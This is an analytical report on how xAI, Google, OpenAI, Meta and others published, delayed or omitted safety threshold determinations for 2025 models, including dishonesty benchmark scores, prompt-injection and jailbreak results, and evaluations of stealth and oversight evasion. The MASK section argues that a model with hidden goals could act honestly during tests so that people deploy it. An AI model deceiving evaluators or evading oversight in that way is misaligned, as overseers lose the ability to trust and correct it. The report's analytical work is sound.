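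In August, xAI described that test's questions as covering several languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian. In November, it disclosed that its earlier cards had reported results for the English prompts only, because of an error in the settings. On the full set, Grok 4.1 answered 7 percent of the harmful requests in its thinking mode and 5 percent in its other mode. xAI warned that these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The new results still make the zeros in the Grok 4 card less reassuring, since people can ask for help with weapons in any language.

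xAI therefore still had not published a threshold determination for Grok 4. It wrote that the model presented a low risk, but it did not state that Grok 4 had met either of its own criteria. Readers can work out for themselves that the API version met the MASK limit in August. They have no figure from which to work out anything about restricted queries.

### The MASK limit and the next three models

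The MASK limit was at least specific enough for outsiders to check. In the Grok Code Fast 1 card, dated August 26, six days after the framework, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, which exceeded the limit. The company released the model anyway and did not mention the limit in the card.

xAI did explain why the score didn't worry it. It suggested that the safety training was partly responsible, because that training teaches the model to answer every request that doesn't show a clear intention to do something prohibited. It wrote that Grok Code Fast 1 was for coding, that it didn't expect wide use of the model as a general assistant, and that the result therefore raised no serious concerns. It also judged the overall risk to be low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous-capability test.

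The comparison with Grok 4 is accurate. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7 percent on VCT and 22.5 percent on Cybench, about half of Grok 4's results, but it still exceeded the draft's example thresholds on three of the five tests in the table. The point about risk is reasonable, since a weaker model can do less damage if it escapes control. But the framework has no exception for weaker models, though one would be easy to write.

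The point about coding is less convincing. xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general-purpose chat through the API. The review *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model takes many steps on its own as an agent than when it only talks. Another result in the card supports this. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile text or tools can divert an agent from its task, attackers succeeded 26.9 percent of the time against Grok Code Fast 1, compared with 2 percent for Grok 4. Being easy to hijack is a bad quality in a model that edits files and runs commands, though it is different from being dishonest.

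xAI could have invoked the clause that lets benefits outweigh a bad test result for a particular type of release. It would then have had to admit that there was a bad result to outweigh, and to explain what the benefits were. It didn't do this, so the release broke the rule as xAI had written it.

A less noticed case followed in September, when xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when the model reasoned before answering and 63 percent when it did not. Both modes were available to users, and the non-reasoning mode was over the limit. xAI called the difference interesting and again did not mention the limit.

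The same card conflicts with the framework on another point. xAI had written in August that it "directly instructs its models to not deceive", and it wrote in the new card that it had given Grok 4 Fast such an instruction. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the deployed prompt contained no explicit instruction of this kind. Adding one reduced the rate to 21 percent with reasoning and 54 percent without, so the non-reasoning mode would have exceeded the limit even with the instruction. xAI advised developers especially concerned about truthfulness to turn on reasoning and write the instruction themselves, although the framework had made that safeguard xAI's responsibility.

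Grok 4.1 followed in November, with dishonesty rates just under the 50 percent limit: 49 percent in thinking mode and 46 percent otherwise. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* mistakenly gives the 49 percent as an honesty rate. On a 1,000-question test, chance alone can move a score this size by about three percentage points in either direction, so 49 percent is too close to the limit to be a clear pass. It was also worse than Grok 4's 43 percent, although xAI wrote that it had trained the new model to be honest and that this training had reduced its lying.

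### Restricted queries in the later cards

xAI gave no result against the restricted-query limit for Grok Code Fast 1 or Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4.1 is the first model for which it published anything close. xAI tested its new input filter on an internal set of questions seeking restricted knowledge, and reported how many got through:

| Questions about | Asked directly | With a prompt injection (text meant to trick the filter) |
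|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The framework's 5 percent limit could cover only direct questions or also attempts to trick the system, and xAI did not clarify which. These figures are well within the limit under the first reading, but under the second, the filter alone falls well short of meeting it.

Both readings are uncertain, partly because xAI did not identify this question set as the one it had built with SecureBio. The figures also describe only the filter, while the limit concerns whether the system answers. A question that passes the filter still reaches a model trained to refuse some requests, so Grok 4.1 may have answered fewer questions than the filter let through.

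xAI (2025) repeated both limits unchanged in a framework dated December 30, which it wrote to comply with a new California law. In April 2026 xAI wrote only that Grok 4.20's filter refused "almost all" direct requests of this kind, without a number. It was July 2026 before the company reported how often a complete system refused dangerous questions in these fields: 97.9 percent of the time for biology and 96.7 percent for chemistry, in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026).

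### What a MASK score tells us about loss of control

xAI's record on MASK is unflattering, but it would matter more if MASK scores were a good measure of the danger. Stein-Perlman argues that the scores have almost nothing to do with the danger.

His main objection is that a dangerous model could pass. The fear behind loss of control is that a model has its own goals and deceives people to advance them. Such a model would have reason to behave honestly during testing so that people would trust and deploy it, and no benchmark of this kind can distinguish it from an honest one. xAI accepts part of this objection, writing in its August framework that a model which recognises a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not.

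A model with hidden aims might also do well on the test, because it would have good reason to behave honestly while people were checking, so that they would trust and deploy it. No benchmark of this kind can distinguish such a model from one that is honest. xAI partly acknowledged this in its August framework, writing that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not.

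Stein-Perlman also thinks the 50 percent limit would be far too lenient even if the test measured something relevant. Evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no settled belief don't count as lies, so a model could meet the limit while rarely giving an honest answer. He gives the example of Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, which lied on 63 percent of the questions and was honest on only 14 percent. And if xAI trains its models to score well on MASK, the score will become less and less informative about how they behave elsewhere.

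He would stop basing the decision on a single advance test and prefers approaches he associates with xAI's rivals. Google DeepMind plans to rely partly on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if its aims are bad. Anthropic audits its models for signs of bad aims. These methods require much more work than running a benchmark, and xAI had only a handful of safety staff.

The objections to what MASK measures seem right. If MASK is such a poor test of loss-of-control risk, a score of 71.9 percent is weak evidence that Grok Code Fast 1 was dangerous, and xAI's lack of alarm was more reasonable than it looks. In that case, xAI's mistake was choosing MASK as its only numerical limit on this risk. But xAI did choose it, then released one model over the limit within about a week and another within a month, and did not mention the limit in either model card.

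xAI has since moved some way towards its critic on what the test measures. For Grok 4.5, xAI used a modified version of MASK that no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role, and the dishonesty rate came out at 0.67 percent. Grok 4.5 is a newer model and may simply lie less. Still, a fall from 43 percent to under 1 percent is what one would expect if most of the earlier "lies" had been models playing the part that the test gave them.

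## Why did Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report come after its release?

Google took 34 days to publish a threshold determination for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model of early 2025. The determination gave a verdict on each threshold in Google's safety framework and was much fuller than anything xAI published about Grok. Google's main explanation for the delay was that the model was "experimental", so much of the dispute is about when a model counts as released.

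### From launch to verdict

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it an experimental version and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Developers could use it immediately in Google AI Studio, a site for trying out the company's models, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. The announcement contained no safety results, and the weekly newsletter Transformer pointed out that it didn't contain the word "safety".

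On Saturday, March 29, Google began giving the model to everyone who used the free app. The company said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", according to Li's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*.

On April 2, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she argued that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves them, and publishes a model card when the production version launches. She also said that Google had already run safety tests.

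Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after the launch. Much of the card, which is about six pages long, describes the model and its benchmark scores. It lists tests under Google's safety framework among the work done, but gives no results from them and no conclusion. Its safety figures concern everyday content rules, which the model broke 3.6 percentage points less often in text, for example, than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

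The results appeared twelve days later, in an expanded 17-page card that TIME dates to April 28. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The May 9 edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives a determination for each threshold. A long technical report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June with the finished model. It includes newer scores, the same determinations and a section on outside testing.

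### Seven thresholds and one early warning

Google calls its risk thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning. If a model's test results stay under the alert threshold, Google considers it unlikely that any model it builds before the next round of testing will reach that critical capability level.

The table gives the June determinations. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

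| Critical capability level | What a model at this level could do | Google's verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift 1 | Help someone with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties | Not reached | Detailed, accurate answers, but no consistent or complete help with the key bottlenecks |
| Cyber Autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Not reached | Solved 1 of 13 hard challenges in the autonomous-attack tests |
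| Cyber Uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Not reached, but alert threshold crossed | Solved 6 of 12 hard challenges in a test of key skills |
| Machine Learning R&D Autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | Not reached | Scored below the alert threshold on research engineering tasks |
| Machine Learning R&D Uplift 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Likely no" | No dedicated test; Google inferred it from the result for autonomy |
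| Instrumental Reasoning 1 | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out a serious loss of control | Not reached | Solved 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 2 of 5 stealth challenges |
| Instrumental Reasoning 2 | Do the same even while people monitor its outputs | Not reached | Follows from the verdict on level 1 |

In its own summary table, the Gemini Team marked all seven levels as not reached, so the "likely no" appears only in the text.

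The most important finding was Google's warning that a revised model might reach Cyber Uplift 1 within a few months. Google said it was preparing a response plan, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Google DeepMind had written in its framework that most such plans would focus on preventing model theft and on measures such as safety training and misuse filters.

The March version solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, which Google says require the skills of an experienced security professional, and the June version solved 6. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. In June it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other Gemini models 10 to 30, so part of the model's lead over its predecessors may come from the extra attempts. Google didn't publish the score that triggers the alert or the score that would mean the model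 had reached the level. The model scored between the two, but readers can't tell how close it was to the upper one.

Google's argument about the model's ability to do AI research changed between May and June. In May it wrote that the model was "still far from matching human performance", at roughly 10 to 30 percent of what experts achieve on average. In June it reported that the model's best runs scored between 50 and 125 percent of the best human-written solutions. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because Google had revised its scoring method. But Google also needed a new reason for its verdict. It said it had set the alert threshold above human performance because short, self-contained tasks are especially easy for AI. That reason is sensible, but Google hadn't given it in May, and outsiders can't check it without knowing the threshold.

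The verdicts also cover versions of the model that Google did not fully test. For the May 6 version, Google repeated only some of the cyber tests and relied on the March results for everything else. The June scores for stealth and situational awareness also come from the March version. The alert thresholds are partly meant to allow this, because if a model scores comfortably below a threshold, Google has some assurance about the next few months of revisions.

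### Had Google finished the tests by launch day?

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, thought the April model card might be thin either because Google hadn't finished its safety testing or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google's statements don't settle whether it ran the framework tests before release. On April 2, its spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", but Google listed both separately from the framework tests in the April card. The card is stronger evidence that the tests came first, because Google wrote in it that its evaluations, including the framework tests, "were held prior to release". By May 9, however, Google had removed "prior to release" from that sentence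 and moved the framework tests out of the list. This may have been ordinary editing, since the card by then covered two versions of the model, but it removed the only published statement that the framework tests came before release.

In the May edition, Google also wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical capability level. Google's method permits that inference, which would have let the company launch the new model before having its test results.

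If Google ran the cyber tests before March 25, it probably knew at launch that the model had crossed an alert threshold, but didn't tell the public until about a month later. If it ran them afterwards, it gave its best model to hundreds of millions of people before checking how close the model was to a level at which it could make major cyberattacks ten times cheaper.

The better documented explanation is that Google had a policy of waiting to publish, which Doshi described. But that policy doesn't explain why the April 16 model card left out results that Google released twelve days later, since Google had already decided to publish by then. Most likely, the framework results, or at least the write-up, weren't ready.

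### Which day was the release?

Google told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that it would publish a full report once per model family, when the final version became generally available. If the release date is general availability in June, the technical report was roughly on time and the threshold determination was about seven weeks early. Counting from the day the public got access, the first model card was three weeks late, the determination nearly five weeks late, and the technical report about twelve weeks late.

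Journalists sometimes confuse the two meanings of "release". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, writes that the longer report appeared in late June, "months after the full version was released". That is correct only if the March launch was the full version, which Google denied.

Doshi's defence relied on the release being limited, but Google had already begun opening the model to every user of the free app when she gave it. Some limits remained, since Google planned to charge for heavier use, but anyone could ask the model a question, which is what matters for misuse.

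The "experimental" label also had little to do with the model itself. Google explained in a footnote to the May card that the model it had earlier called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the one it now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore described the model people had been using since March 25, so Google could in principle have documented it in March.

Google's own account of how it releases models further weakens the defence. In an April 22 report to the OECD, which monitors companies' use of a G7 code of conduct on AI, Google (2025) called gradual deployment "a critical risk mitigation". It described testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted outside testers, then to a small portion of its users. Gemini 2.5 Pro went to paying subscribers on the first day and to free users on the fifth.

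On Google's reading, the company kept its Seoul promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, because it had published its assessment well before June. That reading would exempt any model in preview, however many people were using it. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists no card for it. The commitments would never have applied to that model. Such an exemption is hard to reconcile with commitments about preventing severe harm.

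The critics' reading fits the purpose of the Seoul text better, but it doesn't fully prove their case. If deployment means public access, Google had to assess the risks by March 25, and it says it ran tests before then. The report was late by any ordinary standard, and a month of silence about Google's most capable model was hardly transparent. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for publication, so the delay alone didn't break an explicit term.

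Google has a weaker defense under the White House commitments, because they tie reports to public releases. Transformer and Fortune both concluded that the commitments covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had advertised as the leader on common benchmarks. But the commitments don't set a deadline either, so Google could still answer that its report was only delayed.

### The lawmakers' letter

On August 29, 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, they told Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (PauseAI UK, 2025). The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

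Nolan reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluation reports on all future models. They also asked it to name the government agencies and independent groups that took part in testing each release, with exact dates.

The letter relies on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help assess their models' risks. PauseAI's separate timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, calls the late report a violation of the spirit of the commitments and Google's silence about government testing an explicit violation. The second charge is stronger because a company can satisfy paragraph VIII by saying that no government was involved. Google could again point to the lack of a deadline, but it had little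 excuse for not answering when Fortune asked directly in April about the British and American institutes.

In reply to the letter, Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models undergo rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI [the UK AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on March 25, a detail that the statement leaves out. This is the best evidence available on the timing, and it is credible because the admission doesn't help Google. The company didn't give the exact date it shared the model. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

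Google's statement about the institute was therefore accurate, but the institute's work could not have affected the decision to give the public access. The work could have affected the June version, which is the release by Google's definition.

The June report suggests that much of the other outside testing also came late. The Gemini Team wrote there that external groups had focused on the 05-06 version, which Google released on May 6 (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*). These groups had access for some weeks and did not test the final model. The Gemini Team said the groups included civil society and commercial organisations, and didn't mention a government body.

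Google didn't clearly break the Seoul text by sharing the model late with the British institute. The text asks companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", and Google's home government is American, not British. But Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models to test, and outside testing done after a launch can't inform the decision to launch.

In the replies that TIME and Nolan quote, Google partly met the third request by naming testers, but it did not define deployment or give a timetable for future reports.

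## Which other 2025 releases lacked a determination, and what reasons were given?

Seven weeks before Google, OpenAI had also released a product, Deep Research, before publishing its safety findings, and had also described the first release as limited. But OpenAI gave a one-line verdict the day after release and published the full system card when it had said it would. OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4.1, as did Meta about Llama 4. Several Chinese developers and France's Mistral AI had published no thresholds to judge a model against.

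### Deep Research got a verdict first and evidence later

Deep Research is an agent in ChatGPT that spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI released it on February 2, 2025, to Pro subscribers, who could make up to 100 requests a month. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release as a standalone model until April.

OpenAI wrote in a February 3 addendum to *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had tested the underlying model and identified it as "Medium" risk. It promised a system card when it opened the product to Plus subscribers. It gave them access on February 25, 23 days after the launch, and its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) has the same date.

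"Medium" comes from the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI replaced in April. That version had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. The addendum's rating therefore meant that the model was below High, the threshold that would have blocked its release. This was a threshold determination, though the addendum gave only a single overall rating and no test results.

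The card rated the model Medium for each of the four risks OpenAI then tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and the model's ability to act autonomously. This was OpenAI's first Medium rating for cybersecurity. The *o3-mini System Card*, for example, had given a Low rating. OpenAI also warned that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have meant a High rating. The public had known OpenAI's determination for 23 days before learning how close the model was to High.

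The biology results were mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the released model scored 55 percent and a version without the extra safety training scored 62 percent, both above the average human score. But when the testers asked for written corrections to faulty lab protocols, the released model scored at most 28 percent, compared with a median of 42 percent for scientists with PhDs.

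Deep Research solved 70 percent of professional-level hacking challenges when it could browse the web and had 12 attempts at each. OpenAI found that in many attempts the model had looked up hints or published solutions. After OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate on a single try fell from 29.6 to 17.7 percent, roughly what the model achieved without the web. OpenAI added that the model stayed below High even with those attempts included.

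OpenAI gave two reasons for the wait. It called the first release limited, and it wrote in the card that it had used the time before widening access to test selected risks further. The first reason is more convincing than in Google's case, because OpenAI limited Deep Research to Pro subscribers until the card was out, whereas Google began opening Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users within days. The second reason is weaker, because OpenAI could probably have published the four ratings and the biology warning on the first day. It says it completed its framework evaluations before the Pro launch.

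### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" defence

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions to developers through its API. It published no system card, and Nolan reports that OpenAI announced it would not do so. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed it on many benchmarks.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, defended the decision in May, when the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model* quotes his post on X. He wrote that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", so the safety considerations, though substantial, were different from those for frontier models.

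The company's scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* mostly support the claim that stronger models existed:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 54.6% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
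| Aider polyglot, "diff" format (editing code) | 52.9% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% |

GPT-4.1 scored below both reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, in science and mathematics. OpenAI advertised it as "a leading model for coding", and it beat both models at fixing software but scored below them on the other coding test.

There is a sensible safety argument for this, since if a stronger model is below the High threshold, a weaker one should be too. OpenAI reported that o3 was below High on April 16, two days after it released GPT-4.1. In February, it had rated Deep Research, which used an early version of o3, as Medium. OpenAI had good grounds to think that GPT-4.1 was below High, and nothing published since suggests otherwise.

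Heidecke compared the models' "intelligence" in general, but OpenAI's thresholds are for particular abilities, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one of them. OpenAI could have made a determination just by writing that GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 at biology, hacking and AI research, and was therefore below High in all three. xAI later argued along these lines for Grok Code Fast 1 and published the scores.

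OpenAI's handling of GPT-4.5 also counts against this reasoning. OpenAI (2025) published a system card for that model on February 27, although it was a research preview that also trailed o1 and o3-mini in science and mathematics, and OpenAI reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. OpenAI later advised developers to move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.1, which had no system card, and planned to switch GPT-4.5 off in the API on July 14.

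The larger problem is that OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier models, and so which ones its promise to publish findings covered. If a company decides that a model isn't a frontier model, it doesn't have to publish the results others would need to check that decision.

The White House commitments of 2023 cover only models beyond the industry frontier, so whether they called for a report on GPT-4.1 depends on which frontier is meant. If it is the frontier of mid-2023, which included GPT-4, OpenAI probably should have published a report, because it says GPT-4.1 outperforms GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4, "across the board". If the frontier moves as better models come out, GPT-4.1 was outside the commitments. On that reading, though, a company could release any number of very capable models without reports, as long as a better one was already available.

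OpenAI did publish some safety results for GPT-4.1 in May. McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* reports that the company launched a Safety Evaluations Hub alongside GPT-4.1's release in ChatGPT. Neowin's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT following user demand* says the hub hosts standard safety evaluations, starting with a subset. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, behind o3 and even GPT-4o-mini, but 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from people. These scores measure safeguards, so they can't show whether the model's abilities had reached a risk threshold.

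### Llama 4's card stopped short of Meta's own levels

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. It published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so people could download the models and run them on their own computers. Nolan compares the accompanying model card to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also short and lacked detail.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework was in force by then. Version 1.1, dated February 3, set three levels for cyber risks and for chemical and biological risks (Meta, 2025). The levels depend on "threat scenarios", such as a small group of unskilled people carrying out complex laboratory work, or an AI system breaking into a well-protected company from start to finish.

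| Level | What the model does | What Meta will do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help towards a threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Gives significant help, but does not enable a whole scenario | Not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |

Meta did not assign Llama 4 to any of these levels in the card. For chemical and biological weapons, it wrote that it had tested whether the model could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors". This is very close to the criterion for rating a model High rather than Moderate, but Meta did not report the result.

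Meta did reach a conclusion about Llama 4's cyber risks. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, in which a Stanford research centre scores how open Meta is about its models, quotes Meta's finding that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This rules out the Critical risk level in Meta's framework, but less clearly the High level, because a model could give attackers significant help without enabling a catastrophe. The framework would forbid releasing a model at either level. A generous reader could take "plausibly enabling" to cover both, but Llama 4 would still have a determination for only one of the framework's two areas of risk.

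Stanford CRFM gave Meta a point for publishing its risk thresholds, but none for disclosing the results of its risk evaluations or which outside organisations had evaluated the model before release.

Some developers may not have seen the cyber conclusion. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, an edited copy of Meta's model card on Microsoft's cloud platform, describes the cyber tests at length but omits the sentence stating the results. Microsoft may have cut the sentence, or Meta may have added it after Microsoft made the copy.

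Meta doesn't appear to have given a reason for leaving out the levels. It might have argued that the framework didn't apply to Maverick, because the document defines a frontier model in two ways. The scope section includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, whereas the glossary includes only those that exceed them. Maverick scored 69.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, below the scores OpenAI had reported for o1 and o3-mini, so the glossary's definition would probably have excluded it. But Meta used the framework's vocabulary in the card, where it wrote about threat modelling and "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes", which suggests that it was following at least part of the process.

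Meta did not promise in its framework to publish a risk level for each model. It said it planned to keep sharing "relevant information" through model cards and research papers. The Seoul commitments, which Meta had signed, required it to assess the risks before release, and Meta says it did. The complaint about Llama 4 is therefore about transparency, because Meta did not publish most of the outcome.

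Open weights make the timing of a determination more important. Gemini 2.5 Pro runs on Google's computers, so when Google found that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold, it could still add filters, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Meta can't recall copies that people have downloaded. It offers filters such as Llama Guard, but people who run the model themselves can leave them out or retrain the model to refuse less. If Meta had discovered three weeks after the launch that Llama 4 was at High, it would have been too late to withhold the model, as its framework requires.

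Meta argues that openness lets outside experts study a model and improve everyone's understanding of its risks. That is an advantage over a closed model with a model card that gives little detail. But most outsiders can begin only once the weights are public, so their work can't replace a judgment made before release. Meta may well have made that judgment internally. Its revised framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has since added loss of control as a third area of risk.

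### Developers with no thresholds to report against

A developer without risk thresholds can't determine whether a model has crossed one, however many test results it publishes. METR's December 2025 list of twelve developers with published frameworks does not include Mistral or the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

Only some of the Chinese developers had signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories named in the UK government's announcement. MLex (2025) reported on February 7, 2025, that MiniMax and 01.ai had also joined, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list, and they hadn't signed the White House commitments either. People can reasonably criticise these three for releasing powerful models without thresholds, but not for breaking the Seoul commitments.

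Mistral was one of the original sixteen signatories in Seoul, so it owed a framework by the Paris summit. If METR's list is complete, Mistral still had none ten months after the summit. That is a clearer failure than xAI's, since xAI at least published a draft on time. The same criticism applies to Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, although MiniMax and 01.ai joined only three days before the summit and can hardly have had time to write a framework by then.

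DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, on January 20, 2025, with a technical report that contained no safety evaluations. On September 17, Nature published DeepSeek's paper on the model, with a safety report in the supplementary material. DeepSeek had tested how R1 handled harmful requests and jailbreaks in several languages, and it rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that anyone could retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

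This was an improvement, and no Seoul commitment obliged DeepSeek to make it. But the tests mainly measured whether R1 would refuse, and DeepSeek itself said that other people can undo an open model's refusals. It matters more how much such a model could help someone once the refusals are gone. DeepSeek set no level of ability at which it would have withheld the weights, so readers had to judge the risk for themselves. Government institutes later ran their own tests on some Chinese models.

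### The 2025 cases side by side

The delay in the table runs from the day people outside the company could first use the model to the day of the determination, or to the day of the first safety document if no determination followed. All dates are in 2025.

| Group | Model | First available | What the developer published | Delay in days | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Deep Research | February 2 | Overall rating on February 3; ratings for each risk, with evidence, on February 25 | 1 for the overall rating, 23 for the card | Limited release; more testing before wider access |
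| Late | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Card without a verdict on April 16; determinations on April 28 | 34 | "Experimental" release |
| Document without a determination | DeepSeek R1 | January 20 | Safety report on September 17; DeepSeek had no thresholds | 240 | None found; not a Seoul signatory |
| Document without a determination | Llama 4 | April 5 | Card with a conclusion on cyber risks, but no level from Meta's framework | 0 | None found |
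| Document without a determination | Grok 4 | July 9 | Card on August 20 that called the risk low but did not apply xAI's two limits | 42 | None found |
| Document without a determination | Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast | August and September | Cards with scores over xAI's dishonesty limit and no mention of the limit | About 0 | For Grok Code Fast 1, that it was a weaker model meant for coding; none for Grok 4 Fast |
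| Never | Grok 3 | February | No card | No end date | None found, though xAI called the release an "early preview" |
| Never | GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No card; scores on standard safety tests in May | No end date | "Not a frontier model" |
| Never | Models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral | Various | No framework on METR's list, so no thresholds to apply | No end date | None found; only Mistral had signed in Seoul |

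## What can an outsider infer from silence alone?

xAI never published a model card for Grok 3, and OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1. For these models, people outside the company have only its silence to go on, and for several weeks the same was true of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Economists have studied a very similar problem since about 1980: what should buyers conclude when a seller could describe a product's quality but keeps quiet?

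The argument that buyers should assume the worst when a seller stays silent depends on conditions that AI developers mostly don't meet.

### Why buyers should assume the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can leave the label blank, but can't lie about the number because anyone can count the apples afterwards.

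Suppose buyers at first assume a blank box is average and pay for 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 would earn more by labelling their boxes, so they do. The remaining blank boxes hold at most 50 apples and about 25 on average, so buyers cut their offer to 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then do better by labelling theirs too. The average of the blank boxes falls to about 12, then 6, and so on, until only sellers with empty boxes have no reason to add a label, a process economists call unravelling.

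Buyers should also be skeptical of vague labels. If a label promises "at least six apples", they should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman's rule is that buyers assume the poorest quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. In the case of Grok 4, Dan Hendrycks said in July 2025 that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. A buyer in Grossman's model would therefore assume the worst results that such tests could have produced.

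*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion from a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

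Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only a few data points. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. Readers can sensibly make the same assumption about a model card that reports a handful of benchmarks, but it can be wrong. Grok 4's score on ProtocolQA, the biology test missing from its card, was less alarming than the virology score xAI included.

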